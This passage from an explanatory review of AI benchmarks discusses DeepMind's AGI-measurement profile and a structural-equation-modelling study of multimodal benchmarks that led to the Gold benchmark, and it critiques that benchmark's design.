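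Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) puts more emphasis on such a profile. It also lists ten abilities, but they include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). DeepMind proposes giving the same unpublished tasks to models and a representative sample of adults, then showing where each model falls within the range of human scores for each ability.

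A profile shows weak areas separately from strong ones, and the human comparison gives the scores a common reference point. But the framework still needs tests that distinguish its ten abilities, and Desai and colleagues' results suggest that it will be difficult to separate even reasoning from knowledge. A single perception score can also mask uneven performance, as it would for Gemini 3 Pro, whose results varied across BabyVision's task types.

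### Sorting multimodal tasks with statistics

*Aligning MLLM Benchmark With Human Preferences via Structural Equation Modeling* (Xiong, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines whether multimodal tests measure the separate abilities they list. It uses structural equation modelling, a statistical method that groups scores under unobserved abilities and estimates how strongly each task is related to its group. The scores come from more than 190 models on MMBench and on BLINK, a test of visual perception.

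A task is redundant if the other tasks predict its scores well. If they explain a share *R*² of the variation in its scores, its redundancy is 1 / (1 − *R*²). MMBench's task of recognising the type of scene had a value of 13.96, so the other tasks explained about 93% of the variation. BLINK's tasks overlapped less, but some were only weakly related to the ability their group was supposed to measure. For its IQ puzzles, the correlation was only 0.35.

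Removing redundant and weakly related tasks barely changed the ranking of the top 50 models on MMBench (the new ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the original) and raised the correlation with human judgements from 0.42 to 0.50. But it didn't make the abilities more distinct. For one pair, the ratio of between-ability to within-ability correlations rose from 1.03 to 1.20, further above the 0.90 limit.

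The team therefore built a new benchmark, Gold, with three abilities inspired by Jean Piaget's theory of child development: perception, memory and reasoning. They assigned 85 tasks from four existing benchmarks to these groups by hand, then had a program remove those that were redundant or weakly related to their group. They report that 12 tasks remained, though their results list only 11:

- **Perception:** colour, counting and reading text
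- **Memory:** recognising artworks and landmarks
- **Reasoning:** six college subjects, including biology, economics and mathematics

The highest overlap ratio was 0.86, between perception and memory, so all three pairs met the limit. The overall fit was slightly poor, with an error of 0.087 where the usual limit is 0.08. The strong links between the tasks and their groups are partly guaranteed, because the program had removed every task with a weak link.

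The groups may also reflect where the tasks came from. Judging by their names, the perception and memory tasks come from MME, which uses yes/no questions, and the reasoning tasks come from MMMU, which is mostly multiple-choice. Reasoning could then be separate from the other two because of the question format, as in the second column of the made-up correlation table. A shared format would also help explain why perception and memory overlap the most.

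The "memory" part of Gold tests whether a model recognises a famous painting or building, which is closer to general knowledge than to remembering the layout of a room. A model could do well on it and still fail to identify where the teddy bear appeared in VSI-SUPER.
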